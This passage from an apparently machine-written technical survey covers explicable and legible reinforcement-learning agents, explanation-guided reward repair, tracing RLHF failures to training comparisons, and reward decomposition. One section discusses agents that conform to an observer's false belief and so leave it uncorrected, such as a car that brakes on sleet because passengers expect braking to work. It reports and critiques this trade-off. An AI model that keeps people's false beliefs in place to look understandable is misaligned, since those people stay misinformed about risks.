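| Ice or slow sand | 92.4 / 92.2 | 93.3 / 90.8 | 26.5 / 26.5 | 90.1 / 90.1 |

The agent with both rewards stayed further from the pit than the shortest path required. It crossed the ice when the sand would have trapped it, and crossed the sand when doing so was only slower. Multiplying policies fails when they conflict. If one policy gives two actions odds of nine to one and the other reverses those odds, their product weights both actions equally.

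The agent with both rewards has the highest explicability score on every map, but the scores are hard to interpret. They are supposed to be negative divergences, which can't be above zero, and they follow the returns closely, so they probably include the return. If so, subtracting the return shows how well each agent matches expectations, and the agent with both rewards matches them best only on the two pit maps (−0.7 and −2.0). On the sand maps, the agent trained on expectations alone matches them almost perfectly (−0.03), which makes sense because it drives into the sand when it is expected to. The new method's advantage on those maps is that it keeps most of the task reward.

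Gong and Zhang also tuned λ by hand for each map, between 2.0 and 2.8, to bring out the differences in behaviour. When the simulated observer had no false beliefs, the method learned the same behaviour as ordinary reinforcement learning.

The experiment with people used a simulated motorway in sleet, where the car in front slowed abruptly. Of 14 participants who gave valid training answers, 12 expected braking to work well despite the slippery road. A car trained only on the task reward steered into the next lane at once. A car trained only on expectations braked, stayed in its lane and came dangerously close to the car in front. A car trained on both rewards braked first and then changed lane.

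| | Both rewards | Task reward only | Expectations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task return | 11.0 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| Average rating from 1 to 10 | 7.6 | 5.0 | 5.9 |

Eleven new participants rated the three cars, and an analysis of variance found a difference among the ratings (p = 0.037). The paper reports no tests between pairs. A rough calculation from its averages and standard deviations gives p of about 0.01 for the combined reward against the task reward, and about 0.09 for the combined reward against expectations alone. This is reasonable evidence, for a study this small, that people prefer some braking to an immediate swerve, but weak evidence that they prefer the compromise to braking alone. The ratings also measure only how much participants liked each car, since nobody asked them what the car was trying to do or whether they now understood braking on sleet.

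### When the observer does not know the goal

Explicable behaviour fits what an observer already believes, usually including the agent's goal, while legible behaviour helps an observer work out a goal they don't know. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) describes two opposite inferences, from a goal to the movement it should produce and from a movement to its goal. Its experiments confirmed that motion suited to one inference can be wrong for the other.

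Suppose a robot is carrying a parcel to shelf B, three rows up and three columns to the right. Shelf A is three rows up and three columns to the left. The robot loses 1 point per step, and it can reach B in six steps whether it starts by going up or right. One observer knows that the parcel is for B, but believes that robots keep to the middle of the hall for as long as possible. Another observer doesn't know which shelf the parcel is for.

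| First step | Probability the informed observer gave this step | Probability of B for the uninformed observer after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 90% | 50% |
| Right | 10% | 88% |

Going up is the explicable choice and going right the legible one, although they cost the same. The first column is an assumption about the observer. The second comes from comparing Q-values. A robot bound for A would need six steps in all if it started upwards and eight if it started to the right, so the probability of B after a step right is

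exp(−6) / [exp(−6) + exp(−8)] = 0.88

*Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) describes Faria and colleagues' Policy Legible MDP, which uses this probability as the agent's reward. The method takes little compute but needs the optimal Q-values for every possible goal in advance.

Legible movement can look odd at first. According to *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026), it should be unexpected enough to make an observer look for a reason, and then make sense once they know the goal. So it often curves away from other possible goals. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how much a robot could exaggerate its movements by keeping it within a set distance of the expected path. Novice users found its goal easier to identify within that distance, but larger exaggerations confused them and lowered their confidence.

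### What legibility costs and earns

Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, add legibility after training. They adjust each Q-value to

Q(s, a) + α log P(π | s, a)

where P is the probability that an observer who sees action a in state s will identify the agent's policy π. In the hall, any positive α makes the robot go right, because both first steps have the same Q-value.

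They tested this in simulated tunnels with patches of four colours. The agent earned points on its own colour and nothing on the others, and hitting an obstacle ended the run. An observer guessing blindly would give the right colour a probability of 25 percent.

| Weight α | Probability given to the right policy | Share of available reward collected | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 80% | 99% |
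| 0.1 | 36% | 80% | 95% |
| 1 | 48% | 76% | 95% |
| 5 | 51% | 75% | 87% |

The agent became more legible by avoiding the other colours. Persiani and Hellström conclude that the loss is noticeable only at high weights. That is fair for the reward, but collisions rose from about 1 percent of runs to 5 percent at the smallest weight they tried. The observer was a program that used the agent's own Q-values, so the gains in legibility depend on an observer who knows exactly how an agent seeking each colour would move.

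Legibility can also raise the task reward when the observer is a teammate. *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two agents that must meet at an exit only the leader knows. If the leader takes its shortest route, the follower can't tell which of two exits it is heading for during the first five steps, and the pair need 18 moves in total. If the leader takes a longer but clearer route, they need 16. At each step, the method subtracts from the reward a penalty for the gap between the follower's estimated belief and the leader's real goal, which encourages the leader to reveal its goal early.

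Rewarding an agent for being understood can distract it from the task. On one map in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025), the observer could see only a few cells. The agent walked to a visible cell that suggested the correct goal and returned to it several times before going to the goal.

### Limiting the sacrifice

A single weight gives a designer poor control over how much reward the agent gives up. The warehouse robot loses 6 points per delivery at λ = 2.4 and 16 at λ = 2.6, and both thresholds would change if the designer counted metres instead of cells. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2024) replaces the weight with a limit on the loss. The agent maximises the return it would get if the observer's beliefs were true, but in every state its real expected return must be at least a fraction δ of the best possible.

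With δ at 0.9, the warehouse robot must earn at least 0.9 × 86 = 77.4 points. It can cross the quiet end for 80 but can't take the direct route for 70, however strongly the onlooker expects it. Hanni and colleagues suggest basing the limit on a cautious but acceptable plan. In one of their cliff maps, the shortest path is worth 94 and the widest safe detour is worth 90, so they propose a δ of 90/94, or about 0.957.

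They also tried the method on a robot helping to set a table. The user expected it to put a napkin beside her plate, unaware that a vase restricted its arm. The most efficient safe plan left the napkin further away. With δ at 0.85, the robot drove round to her side and put the napkin by the plate. At 0.80, it moved the vase out of the way first.

The fraction makes sense only when returns are positive. If the warehouse robot earned nothing for deliveries and only lost points, its best return would be −14, and a δ of 0.9 would require a return of at least −12.6, which no route achieves. An average can also hide a rare disaster. A route worth 86 with a one in a hundred chance of a 500-point accident averages 81 and passes the test. Hanni and colleagues assume that unsafe behaviour shows up as a low return. A later method by Hanni, Zhang and Montaño (2025) drops this assumption and maximises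 the surrogate reward under separate limits on lost task reward and on safety costs.

### Looking understandable and being understood

An agent that conforms to an observer's false belief gives the observer no reason to abandon it. When the warehouse robot takes the direct route, the onlooker sees what they expected, learns nothing about the busy aisle, and may walk into it themselves. The passengers who think brakes work well on sleet see the car brake first, and some of them will later drive home still believing it.

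Observers may also be too confident in their predictions of the agent. The two sand maps have the same layout, and on both the observer believes that sand is easy and ice is dangerous. The agent takes the sand on one map and the ice on the other, because it does what the observer expects only when that doesn't sacrifice too much of its original reward. An observer who had watched it cross the slow sand would be more surprised by the next map than one who had always seen it choose the ice.

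Gong and Zhang reply that some false beliefs come from biases that are hard to change, and that teams often have to communicate sparingly. For example, a driver in an emergency has no time to listen to an explanation of friction. They accept that other false beliefs come from missing information and can change as the person watches. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) allows for this by updating its estimate of the observer's beliefs, and therefore of their expectations, after each action. Gong and Zhang also think a deployed system would need to explain why it sometimes ignores the user's preferences.

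The agent can instead correct the person's belief, as RARE does. Which option is better depends partly on how often the situation will recur. If an explanation takes 30 points' worth of the onlooker's time and conforming loses 16 points per delivery, explaining loses less in total from the second delivery onwards. For a visitor who sees the robot once, conforming loses less. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations in Human-Aware Planning* has the agent plan with both its own model of the task and the one the human attributes to it, so that it can combine explaining and conforming.

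Explaining is also better when the person will act on the same false belief or has to decide how much to trust the agent. Hanni and colleagues describe a robot that avoids putting a box near a full cup of water that the person thinks is empty. Their method makes the robot choose the safer place, but telling the person that the cup is full would also keep them from knocking it over. Conforming is easier to defend when the expectation is a preference, such as which side of a corridor a robot should pass on, because there is no false belief to correct.

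An agent trained by Explicable Policy Search can't easily tell whether an observer expects it to take the sand because they think the sand is firm or because they simply like that route. Its surrogate reward captures the expectation but not the reason for it. Merging the two reasons made the expectation practical to learn, but an agent would have to separate them again to explain itself.

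## Repairing a wrongly learned reward by having the agent explain it

In the warehouse example, the robot had the right reward and the onlooker was mistaken. When an agent learns its reward from people, the agent may be the one that is wrong. In that case, the agent can describe its learned reward to a person who knows what the task is for, and that person can correct the reward. RARE works in the other direction, correcting the person's idea of the task.

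### A pedestrian with two dogs

*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) describes a self-driving car that learns from recorded trips. In the recordings, drivers always stop for a pedestrian walking two dogs, but neither a pedestrian nor a dog ever appears alone. At least four rewards fit these recordings equally well.

| What the reward tells the car to stop for | Pedestrian with dogs | Pedestrian alone | Dog alone | Plastic bag |
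|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | stops | stops | drives on | drives on |
| Pedestrians with dogs | stops | drives on | drives on | drives on |
| Pedestrians or dogs (intended) | stops | stops | stops | drives on |
| Any object | stops | stops | stops | stops |

Only the situation in the first column occurs in the training data. A car that had learned to stop for pedestrians with dogs would match every recorded trip but would hit a loose dog.

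More recordings from the same streets would not help. When Mahmud and colleagues increased their training sets from 2 trajectories to 2,048, accuracy in new situations stopped improving after 128 trajectories for linear rewards and after 1,024 for neural networks. Demonstrating the missing case could be dangerous, because someone would have to send a dog into the road. Their framework, REVEALE, instead has the agent explain its reward in situations it has already seen.

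### Choosing between explanations

The agent first learns from ranked trajectories, which are pairs of runs where one is better than the other, though neither has to be good. Under a candidate reward, a ranking is more probable the further the better run's total reward exceeds the other's. The formula is the same kind that Gong and Zhang used for choices between clips. Multiplying a candidate's prior probability by the probabilities of all the rankings under it shows how probable that candidate is relative to the others. The car's four candidates agree about every recorded trip, so if each starts at 25 percent, the rankings leave it at 25 percent.

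The agent and a human tester then go through a loop:

1. The tester picks a state from the training data, and the agent explains its most probable reward there. The explanation consists of the reward's value and a feature attribution, which is a number for each feature showing how much it contributes.
2. The tester accepts or rejects the explanation.
3. After a rejection, the agent shows the attribution from another candidate reward, and the tester picks whichever of the two is closer to the right reasoning. A tester who can write out the correct attribution may do that instead.
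4. The agent discards every candidate that conflicts with the answers and repeats the process until it passes all the tests.

*Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2024) gives a sample attribution for the car of 0.25 for the pedestrian, 0.15 for the dogs, 0.5 for the two together and 0.1 for the presence of an object. The car behaves correctly in this situation, but a tester can reject the explanation because it gives little weight to dogs alone.

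Suppose the car then offers an alternative that gives 0.5 to the pedestrian and 0.5 to the dogs, and the tester prefers it. The agent keeps only the candidates whose attributions are more similar to the preferred attributions than to the rejected ones. With cosine similarity, where 1 means identical proportions and 0 means nothing in common, the four candidates might compare as follows.

| Candidate gives all the credit to | Similarity to the rejected explanation | Similarity to the preferred explanation | Result |
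|---|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian | 0.43 | 0.71 | kept |
| The pair together | 0.85 | 0 | discarded |
| The pedestrian and the dogs equally | 0.48 | 1 | kept |
| Any object | 0.17 | 0 | discarded |

One more choice, between the two remaining candidates, settles the matter without anyone showing the car a loose dog.

Mahmud and colleagues prove that if the explanations are random, each choice halves the set of possible linear rewards on average, so seven choices remove about 99 percent of the set. They caution that real explanations may not be random. When there are many features, removing that much of the set can still leave a wide range for each weight. With ten features and an even cut in every direction, each weight's range would still be 63 percent as wide as before. Their experiments used 64 choices for linear rewards and 256 for neural networks.

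They also prove that a single correct attribution written by the tester removes all ambiguity from a linear reward. This is not very useful, because the gradient-based attribution of a linear reward is just the list of feature weights, and a tester who could write that list would not need the agent to learn the reward. It is more reasonable to ask a person to recognise the better of two lists.

### Five tasks and a misleading kind of explanation

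Mahmud and colleagues tested REVEALE on five small tasks with misleading training data. In one, water was always in the same places in training but in different places in testing, so an agent could learn to avoid the places instead of the water. In another, lava never appeared in training. In a route-planning task, roads with good mobile reception also tended to have bad accident records, and in a coin-collecting game, coins and enemies kept their colours until the test. The fifth task was the one with the dogs.

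They compared three ways of calculating an attribution. The gradient measures how much the reward changes when a feature changes. A saliency map uses the size of the gradient but drops its sign. LIME fits a simple linear model to the reward around the chosen state. The table gives the average test reward over 60 runs when the tester chose between pairs of explanations.

| What the agent learned from | Water | Dogs | Lava | Routes | Coins |
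|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings only | −6.33 | −4.19 | −7.72 | −6.20 | 0.00 |
| Rankings and gradients | 2.00 | −2.01 | −2.50 | −4.41 | 29.11 |
| Rankings and LIME | 2.00 | −2.01 | −2.50 | −5.07 | 29.34 |
| Rankings and saliency maps | 2.00 | −15.6 | −5.50 | −4.51 | 28.57 |
| The true reward | 2.00 | −2.00 | −2.50 | −3.58 | 29.34 |

Gradients brought the agent close to the best possible result in every task except route planning, where its worst result still improved from −24.0 to −4.7. Saliency maps worked in the water task, where the agent only had to learn which feature mattered. In the dog task, the agent did far worse with saliency maps than with no explanations, because it learned that dogs mattered but not whether to stop for them. With five features, up to 32 linear rewards share one saliency map. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that feedback on any of the three kinds of explanation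 improves on rankings alone. That may hold for predicting which trajectory is better, but not for the reward the agent collects.

These experiments used a simulated tester instead of people. It always answered correctly and measured similarity exactly as the agent did. Real testers would make mistakes, and for linear rewards the agent cannot recover from even one, because it gives zero probability to every candidate reward that conflicts with an answer. A tester who is right 99 percent of the time has a 53 percent chance of answering 64 questions without ruling out the true reward. The neural-network version uses a softer penalty that tolerates some errors. An earlier workshop paper, *REVEALE*, by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, also lets the tester decline to answer, which would help people who know when they are unsure.

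Comparing 64 pairs of number lists would also be tiring. In the 2024 paper, Mahmud and colleagues plan to replace the numbers with explanations in ordinary language.

### Looking for what the teacher left out

REVEALE depends on a tester noticing a problem with an explanation. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot looks for gaps in its own training data before it asks for help. In their example, a person teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes they don't care, so the robot learns to ignore the laptop.

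Merker and colleagues call the laptop's distance an underspecified feature, one that matters to the person but that their teaching did not convey. Their model of a demonstrator separates how much a feature matters from how much attention it received. The probability of a path τ is

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

where φᵢ is the total of feature i along the path, θᵢ is its weight in the reward, and βᵢ is how consistently the person attended to it. Suppose one path scores a point higher than another for distance from the laptop, and they are otherwise equal. With a weight of 2 and an attention of 1.5, the person chooses the better path about 20 times as often. If the attention is 0, they choose both equally often, and the same happens if the weight is 0. The formula contains only the product of the two numbers, so no amount of this data can separate indifference from inattention.

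The robot can still use the data to work out which features to ask about. A feature the teacher controls carefully has nearly the same value in every demonstration, while one they neglect varies. A variance that is large for one feature may be small for another, so Merker and colleagues simulate demonstrators who attend to each feature and others who ignore it, and record the variance in both cases. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to compare every possible set of neglected features.

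Suppose the observed variation in laptop distance has a likelihood of 0.1 if the teacher attended to it and 0.6 if they didn't. For the cup's tilt, the corresponding likelihoods are 0.8 and 0.05. If all four explanations are equally probable beforehand, the result is as follows.

| What the teacher neglected | Likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 13% |
| The laptop | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 81% |
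| The cup | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 | 1% |
| Both | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 | 5% |

After concluding that the laptop needs attention, the robot inserts the feature's name into a template, giving a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations that focus on that feature. Unlike RARE's template, which names something the listener doesn't know about the reward, this one names something the robot itself doesn't know.

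The robot then learns from the old and new demonstrations together but gives them different attention values. β is low for the laptop and high for everything else in the old demonstrations, and the reverse in the new ones. The robot therefore learns the laptop's weight mainly from the new demonstrations and the other weights mainly from the old ones.

Irrelevant features also vary widely, because nobody is controlling them. The robot first queries a language model for the features a typical person would consider necessary, so that it doesn't ask the teacher about every apple and fork on the table. This saves the teacher time, but a teacher with an unusual preference about apples would never be asked about it.

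The variance test can also miss a gap caused by the surroundings rather than the teacher. If the laptop always stands at the far edge of the table, every path may pass it at about the same distance even though the teacher never thought about it, and the low variance then looks like careful attention. The self-driving car has this kind of gap, because its drivers stopped every time and so their behaviour did not vary. Merker and colleagues mention poor coverage as one cause of underspecification, but their test is better suited to detecting a teacher's distraction than situations missing from the demonstrations.

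In simulation, the robot received ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four relevant features, followed by up to five new demonstrations. With one neglected feature, it recovered the reward better than a robot that asked about features at random. With two, it still did better, but the margin depended on which two were neglected. When the neglected feature was the cup's height above the table, the robot did well from the start, because paths that were good on the other three features also tended to stay low. A feature can therefore be underspecified without causing much harm.

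### Twelve teachers and a small improvement

Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to teach a real Franka arm by guiding it with their hands. The experimenters told everyone the four objectives: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from the laptop and from people. Each participant taught the robot under three conditions. In one, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first moved according to its current estimate of the task. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about.

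The researchers added each person's demonstrations to a fixed initial set and measured how much the learned reward improved. Their measure was the true reward of the 20 paths the robot now ranked highest, scaled by the range of true rewards among the test paths.

| Before the new demonstrations | Average change in scaled reward |
|---|---|
| The robot gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| The robot showed its current behaviour | −0.016 |
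| The robot named the uncertain feature | +0.021 |

The explanation condition did significantly better than the other two (p < 0.001), but the improvement was only about 2 percent of the range. The additional demonstrations made the robot slightly worse in those two conditions.

The comparison also changes two things at once, because Merker and colleagues applied the special weighting only in the explanation condition. They reasoned that the robot could not assume which feature people had in mind if it had not named one. Without the weighting, the explanation condition's result fell from +0.021 to −0.017, about the same as the others. When they applied the weighting to all three conditions, explanation was still slightly ahead, but the differences were no longer significant. Most of the measured benefit therefore came from how the algorithm used the demonstrations, and the study gives only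 weak evidence that the explanation led people to give better ones.

The explanation changed how people gave demonstrations. Most reported concentrating on the feature the robot had named, while those who had watched the robot move often misjudged what it was missing. People who received the explanation also controlled the other features less tightly. For example, when the robot asked about distance from the person, average distance from the laptop varied more than three times as much between participants as it did without guidance. A robot that gave these demonstrations the same weight as the old ones would lose some of what it had already learned, which is a good reason for the weighting.

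But the average distance from the named object barely changed, partly because people understood the sentence in two ways. Some kept a safe working distance from the laptop, while others moved as far away as they could. Participants' averages on the named feature therefore varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.137 in the laptop task compared with 0.062 without guidance. The robot's sentence directed people's attention to a feature without specifying what the robot needed to learn about it. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour. A more precise question, such as "How close is too close?", might also help.

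Explanations did not significantly reduce workload. Five participants preferred them, five preferred to watch the robot's attempt, and two preferred no guidance. One who liked watching the robot said it was easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory".

The study also doesn't test the hardest parts of the problem. The robot always named the right feature, so the results don't show what happens when the variance test is wrong. A wrong diagnosis could do harm, since the robot would reduce the weight of good demonstrations and ask about something it had already learned. The experimenters also told every teacher to care about all four objectives, so no teacher was indifferent to one. Merker and colleagues propose that a future robot first ask whether the feature matters.

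### Asking easier questions

The same group's October 2026 sequel, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu), argues that asking for another demonstration puts the burden back on someone who has already struggled to give one. Their robot instead shows the person two possible paths and asks which is better.

Robots already used such questions to refine rewards learned from demonstrations. The usual method starts from the reward inferred from the demonstrations, so the robot wastes its early questions correcting mistakes in that reward. Merker and colleagues divide the features into three blocks and treat each differently before the robot asks anything. This table illustrates their approach with invented weights and uncertainties.

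| Feature | Weight suggested by demonstrations | Starting belief for the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop (well taught) | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.6 ± 0.1 |
| Distance from the person (underspecified) | 0.05 ± 0.1 | any permitted value |
| Distance from an apple (irrelevant) | 0.2 ± 0.15 | 0 ± 0.1 |

If the true weight for distance from the person is 0.5, the usual method starts 4.5 standard deviations from that value and needs a lot of evidence to correct its estimate. The new method discards that estimate and keeps the good one for the laptop. A language model is asked ten times whether the apple is relevant, and the more often the answer is no, the more tightly the robot holds the apple's weight near zero.

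The robot then picks the pair of paths whose answer it expects to teach it the most. Since it is now uncertain mainly about the person, it tends to choose paths that differ in their distance from the person. It can also tell its teacher to focus on that distance, in which case it assumes that the answer depends on nothing else.

The first test used simulated teachers on two tasks, carrying a coffee cup and carrying a sharp utensil near a stove. The new starting belief did 13.0 percent better than the usual method after five questions and 11.3 percent better after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of task and neglected features. The largest advantage was 30.8 percent, after four questions in the stove task. Correcting only the irrelevant features helped less, so much of the gain came from discarding misleading estimates of the underspecified ones. When the robot wrongly classified a well-taught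 feature as underspecified, it discarded a good estimate and started from a worse belief.

Twelve new participants then answered ten questions in each of two coffee-carrying tasks under four conditions, with the usual or the new starting belief and with or without an explanation. Both the new starting belief and the explanation significantly improved the learned reward. Each helped about equally on its own, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and lowered the average workload score from about 25 to 17 out of 100. This study provides stronger evidence for explanations than the earlier one because its design separates their effect from that of the starting belief. Some of the benefit may still come from the robot's assumption that people who hear an explanation ignore everything else.

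As before, the robot always knew which feature was underspecified. The participants also gave no demonstrations themselves. A program produced the incomplete set, so the study did not test the whole process from a person's flawed teaching to its repair.

Merker and colleagues also compared the workload with that of people who guided the robot by hand in the earlier study. Physical demand was much lower for questions (3.8 against 31.7), as expected when people click a button instead of moving a robot arm. Overall workload was also lower, but not significantly.

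### When attention stays too narrow

In simulation, explanations helped less reliably. With two underspecified features, they made little difference to a robot that used the new starting belief. With one such feature, they helped for the first few questions, but then the learned reward got worse. In every setting tested, a robot with the usual starting belief eventually learned a worse reward with explanations than without them.

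A teacher who looks at only one feature can't show how much it matters compared with the others. Suppose one path stays further from the person but tilts the cup. A teacher who has heard the explanation chooses that path for its distance and ignores the tilt. The robot learns that distance is good, but not whether it matters more than keeping the coffee from spilling.

This gets worse because the squares of the weights can add up to at most 1, so as the weight of one feature grows, the others have to shrink. If repeated questions push the weight for distance from the person up to 0.9, the squares of all the other weights can add up to at most 0.19. The robot then starts to neglect features it had learned well.

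The human participants showed no such loss after ten questions, and explanations helped them even with the usual starting belief. Ten questions may have been too few for the problem to appear. People may also follow the instruction less strictly than the simulated teacher, which ignored every other feature. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features. If people keep the other features in mind, their answers contain some of the information that the simulated answers lacked, although the robot's model discards it.

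Merker and colleagues suggest asking the teacher to consider more features at once as the robot becomes more certain. After a few questions about distance from the person, for example, the robot could ask about distance and tilt together. They have not yet tested when to make the change, or whether changing the instructions halfway through would confuse people.

### Tracing a bad answer to its training data

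A robot arm's reward may have four or eight named features, but a language model's reward usually has thousands of unnamed internal features. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and the language model learns to produce answers with high scores. If the language model gives a bad answer, no template can name the missing feature. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead explains the answer by finding the human comparisons that led to it.

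In one example, a user has a job interview at a relaxed coffee shop and wants to look professional. The model suggests leggings or high-rise jeans, perhaps with a cropped sweater. The method traces this suggestion partly to a comparison in which someone had asked for comfortable casual trousers and the annotator preferred an answer recommending leggings. That advice was reasonable for the original question, but the reward model applied it to an interview.

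The search uses the output of the reward model's last internal layer, φ, as a list of features. For each training comparison it subtracts the features of the rejected answer from those of the preferred one, and then looks for a weighted average of these differences that reproduces the bad answer:

φ(bad answer) = Σᵢ ωᵢ [φ(preferredᵢ) − φ(rejectedᵢ)]

The weights ωᵢ can't be negative and must add up to 1. Suppose there are only two features and the bad answer is at (3, 1). Three comparisons with differences of (2, 0), (4, 0) and (3, 3), each weighted by one third, reproduce it. If the reward is the sum of the two features, the comparisons are worth 2, 4 and 6, and the answer is worth their average, 4. The algorithm starts with the nearest comparison and adds others in order of distance until some weighted average of them reproduces the answer. If no weighted average of the whole training set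 can do so, the algorithm uses the one that comes closest.

The left side of this equation describes one answer, but the right side describes differences between answers. Adding the same amount to a feature of every answer would move the bad answer without changing any of the differences. The search could then identify different comparisons as the cause, even though the reward model would rank all answers exactly as before.

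After finding the comparisons, Liu and colleagues reverse the reward model's training on them, so that it gives those human choices a lower probability. They then retrain the language model, using the altered reward only on the prompts that had produced bad answers. On the other prompts, a penalty keeps the language model close to its previous behaviour. The penalty is needed because a comparison that misleads the model about interviews may still be useful for questions about casual clothes.

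They tested the method on dialogue and summarisation, using three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. An automatic scoring model, with a threshold chosen by human evaluation, classified 24 to 29 percent of the answers to 500 validation prompts as unsatisfactory. The search attributed these answers to only a little over 2 percent of the training comparisons. The table shows how often the repaired model's answers beat the original model's, according to GPT-4 or a scoring model.

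| | Prompts that had bad answers | All validation prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | 69–81% | 62–79% |
| Without the penalty | 83–92% | 32–51% |

Without the penalty, the model improved greatly on the prompts it was retrained on but usually became worse overall. With the penalty, the improvement also carried over to new prompts. In dialogue, for example, the repair raised the share of the smallest model's answers that GPT-4 preferred over those of a model without reinforcement learning from 68.0 to 78.5 percent.

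Answers that were already satisfactory improved almost as much as the bad ones. For the smallest dialogue model, the scoring model preferred the repaired version on 76.5 percent of the bad prompts and 73.4 percent of all prompts, which implies about 72 percent on the good ones. Liu and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that their method finds the true causes of bad answers, but an improvement this general could come from further training rather than from removing those causes. A more direct test would be to have the reward model unlearn the same number of randomly chosen comparisons, but the paper does not report one.

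Other research gives reason for caution about such explanations. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that influence functions, a common way to estimate how much each training example affects a model, can poorly predict what happens when developers remove or reweight those examples. Liu and colleagues use a different method, but its explanations also need to be checked against the effects of actual changes. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, found a related problem inside two production models. The parts that appeared from a linear calculation to contribute most to a score were not reliably those that changed it most when researchers intervened on them.

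Developers can also trace a bad answer to training data, as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) does using the gradients of a model's internal representations. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) changes one quality of an answer at a time and checks whether the reward model's preference changes. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses similar edits to remove a suspected reason for a score. These edits can show that a reward model favours the wrong quality even when nobody can identify the comparisons it learned this from.

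Liu and colleagues limit their method to cases in which the training data is misleading. If the data contains no comparison about formal clothes, the search will still identify the nearest comparisons, such as the one about leggings, as the cause. Unlearning those comparisons may stop the model from recommending leggings, but someone still has to teach it what to recommend for an interview.

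## Splitting a reward into named parts

Explaining an agent's choice requires knowing which part of its reward led to that choice. A Q-value can't show this because it combines all the parts into a single total. Reward decomposition keeps the parts separate without changing the overall reward, and most verbal explanations of rewards start from the numbers it supplies.

The designer first writes the reward as a sum of components:

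R(s, a) = R₁(s, a) + R₂(s, a) + … + Rₙ(s, a)

The Q-value then splits in the same way:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

Each Q_c counts only the future rewards of kind c. The second equation follows from the first because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) prove that it also holds for weighted sums. They add that each component can be arbitrarily complicated, as long as the components combine by addition. But the second equation holds only if every Q_c is computed for the same policy.

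### Learning one Q-value per component

After every step, an ordinary Q-learning agent moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards the reward it has just received plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. With a decomposed reward, the agent makes this update once for each component, but it still chooses actions by their Q-values summed over all components.

The components may not agree on which next action is best. van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, split rewards to speed up learning, and their method (HRA) uses whichever next action is best for the component in question:

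Q_c(s, a) moves towards r_c + γ · max Q_c(s′, a′)

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), instead find the action a⁺ with the highest total and use it for every component:

Q_c(s, a) moves towards r_c + γ · Q_c(s′, a⁺)

The grid with the +10 and the +100 shows the difference if each corner's reward is a component. The agent goes to the right-hand corner, where the run ends, so the left reward contributes 0 to the value of a first step up and the right reward contributes 59. HRA would give 8.1 and 59 for the same step, although no policy can collect both rewards.

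Such errors can also ruin the agent's behaviour. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an HRA agent on a small grid with cliffs, gold and treasure. When the agent reached the cell directly below the treasure, it walked into a wall repeatedly until the run ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the run and ruled out the gold, but after each bump the agent's estimates still included both.

An HRA agent acts on its component values, but these values don't predict the rewards it will collect. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained simulated cars this way and found that they learned about as well as cars with an undivided reward. This result suggests that the method doesn't make the driving much worse, but it doesn't show that the explanations are accurate.

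Russell and Zimdars, in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already found that learning each component by Sarsa leads to the best overall behaviour. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, including random exploratory moves, so the component values describe an agent that is still exploring. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, saw this effect in a strategy game. Their agent often predicted heavy penalties for harming its allies even when it was attacking an enemy, although after training it seemed to attack allies only when it had no alternative. Only 8 of the 124 people in the study pointed this out.

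The rule that Juozapaitis and colleagues use avoids both problems. They prove that, when a table can hold all the values, each component converges to its correct value under the best overall policy. The proof doesn't cover neural networks.

### Why the car overtakes

Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a slow lorry. Its reward has four components, and the Q-values below are invented.

| Component | Overtake | Stay behind | Difference |
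|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 40 | 28 | +12 |
| Comfort | −4 | −6 | +2 |
| Energy | −14 | −9 | −5 |
| Collisions | −5 | −2 | −3 |
| Total | 17 | 11 | +6 |

The last column, without the total, is what Juozapaitis and colleagues call a reward difference explanation:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

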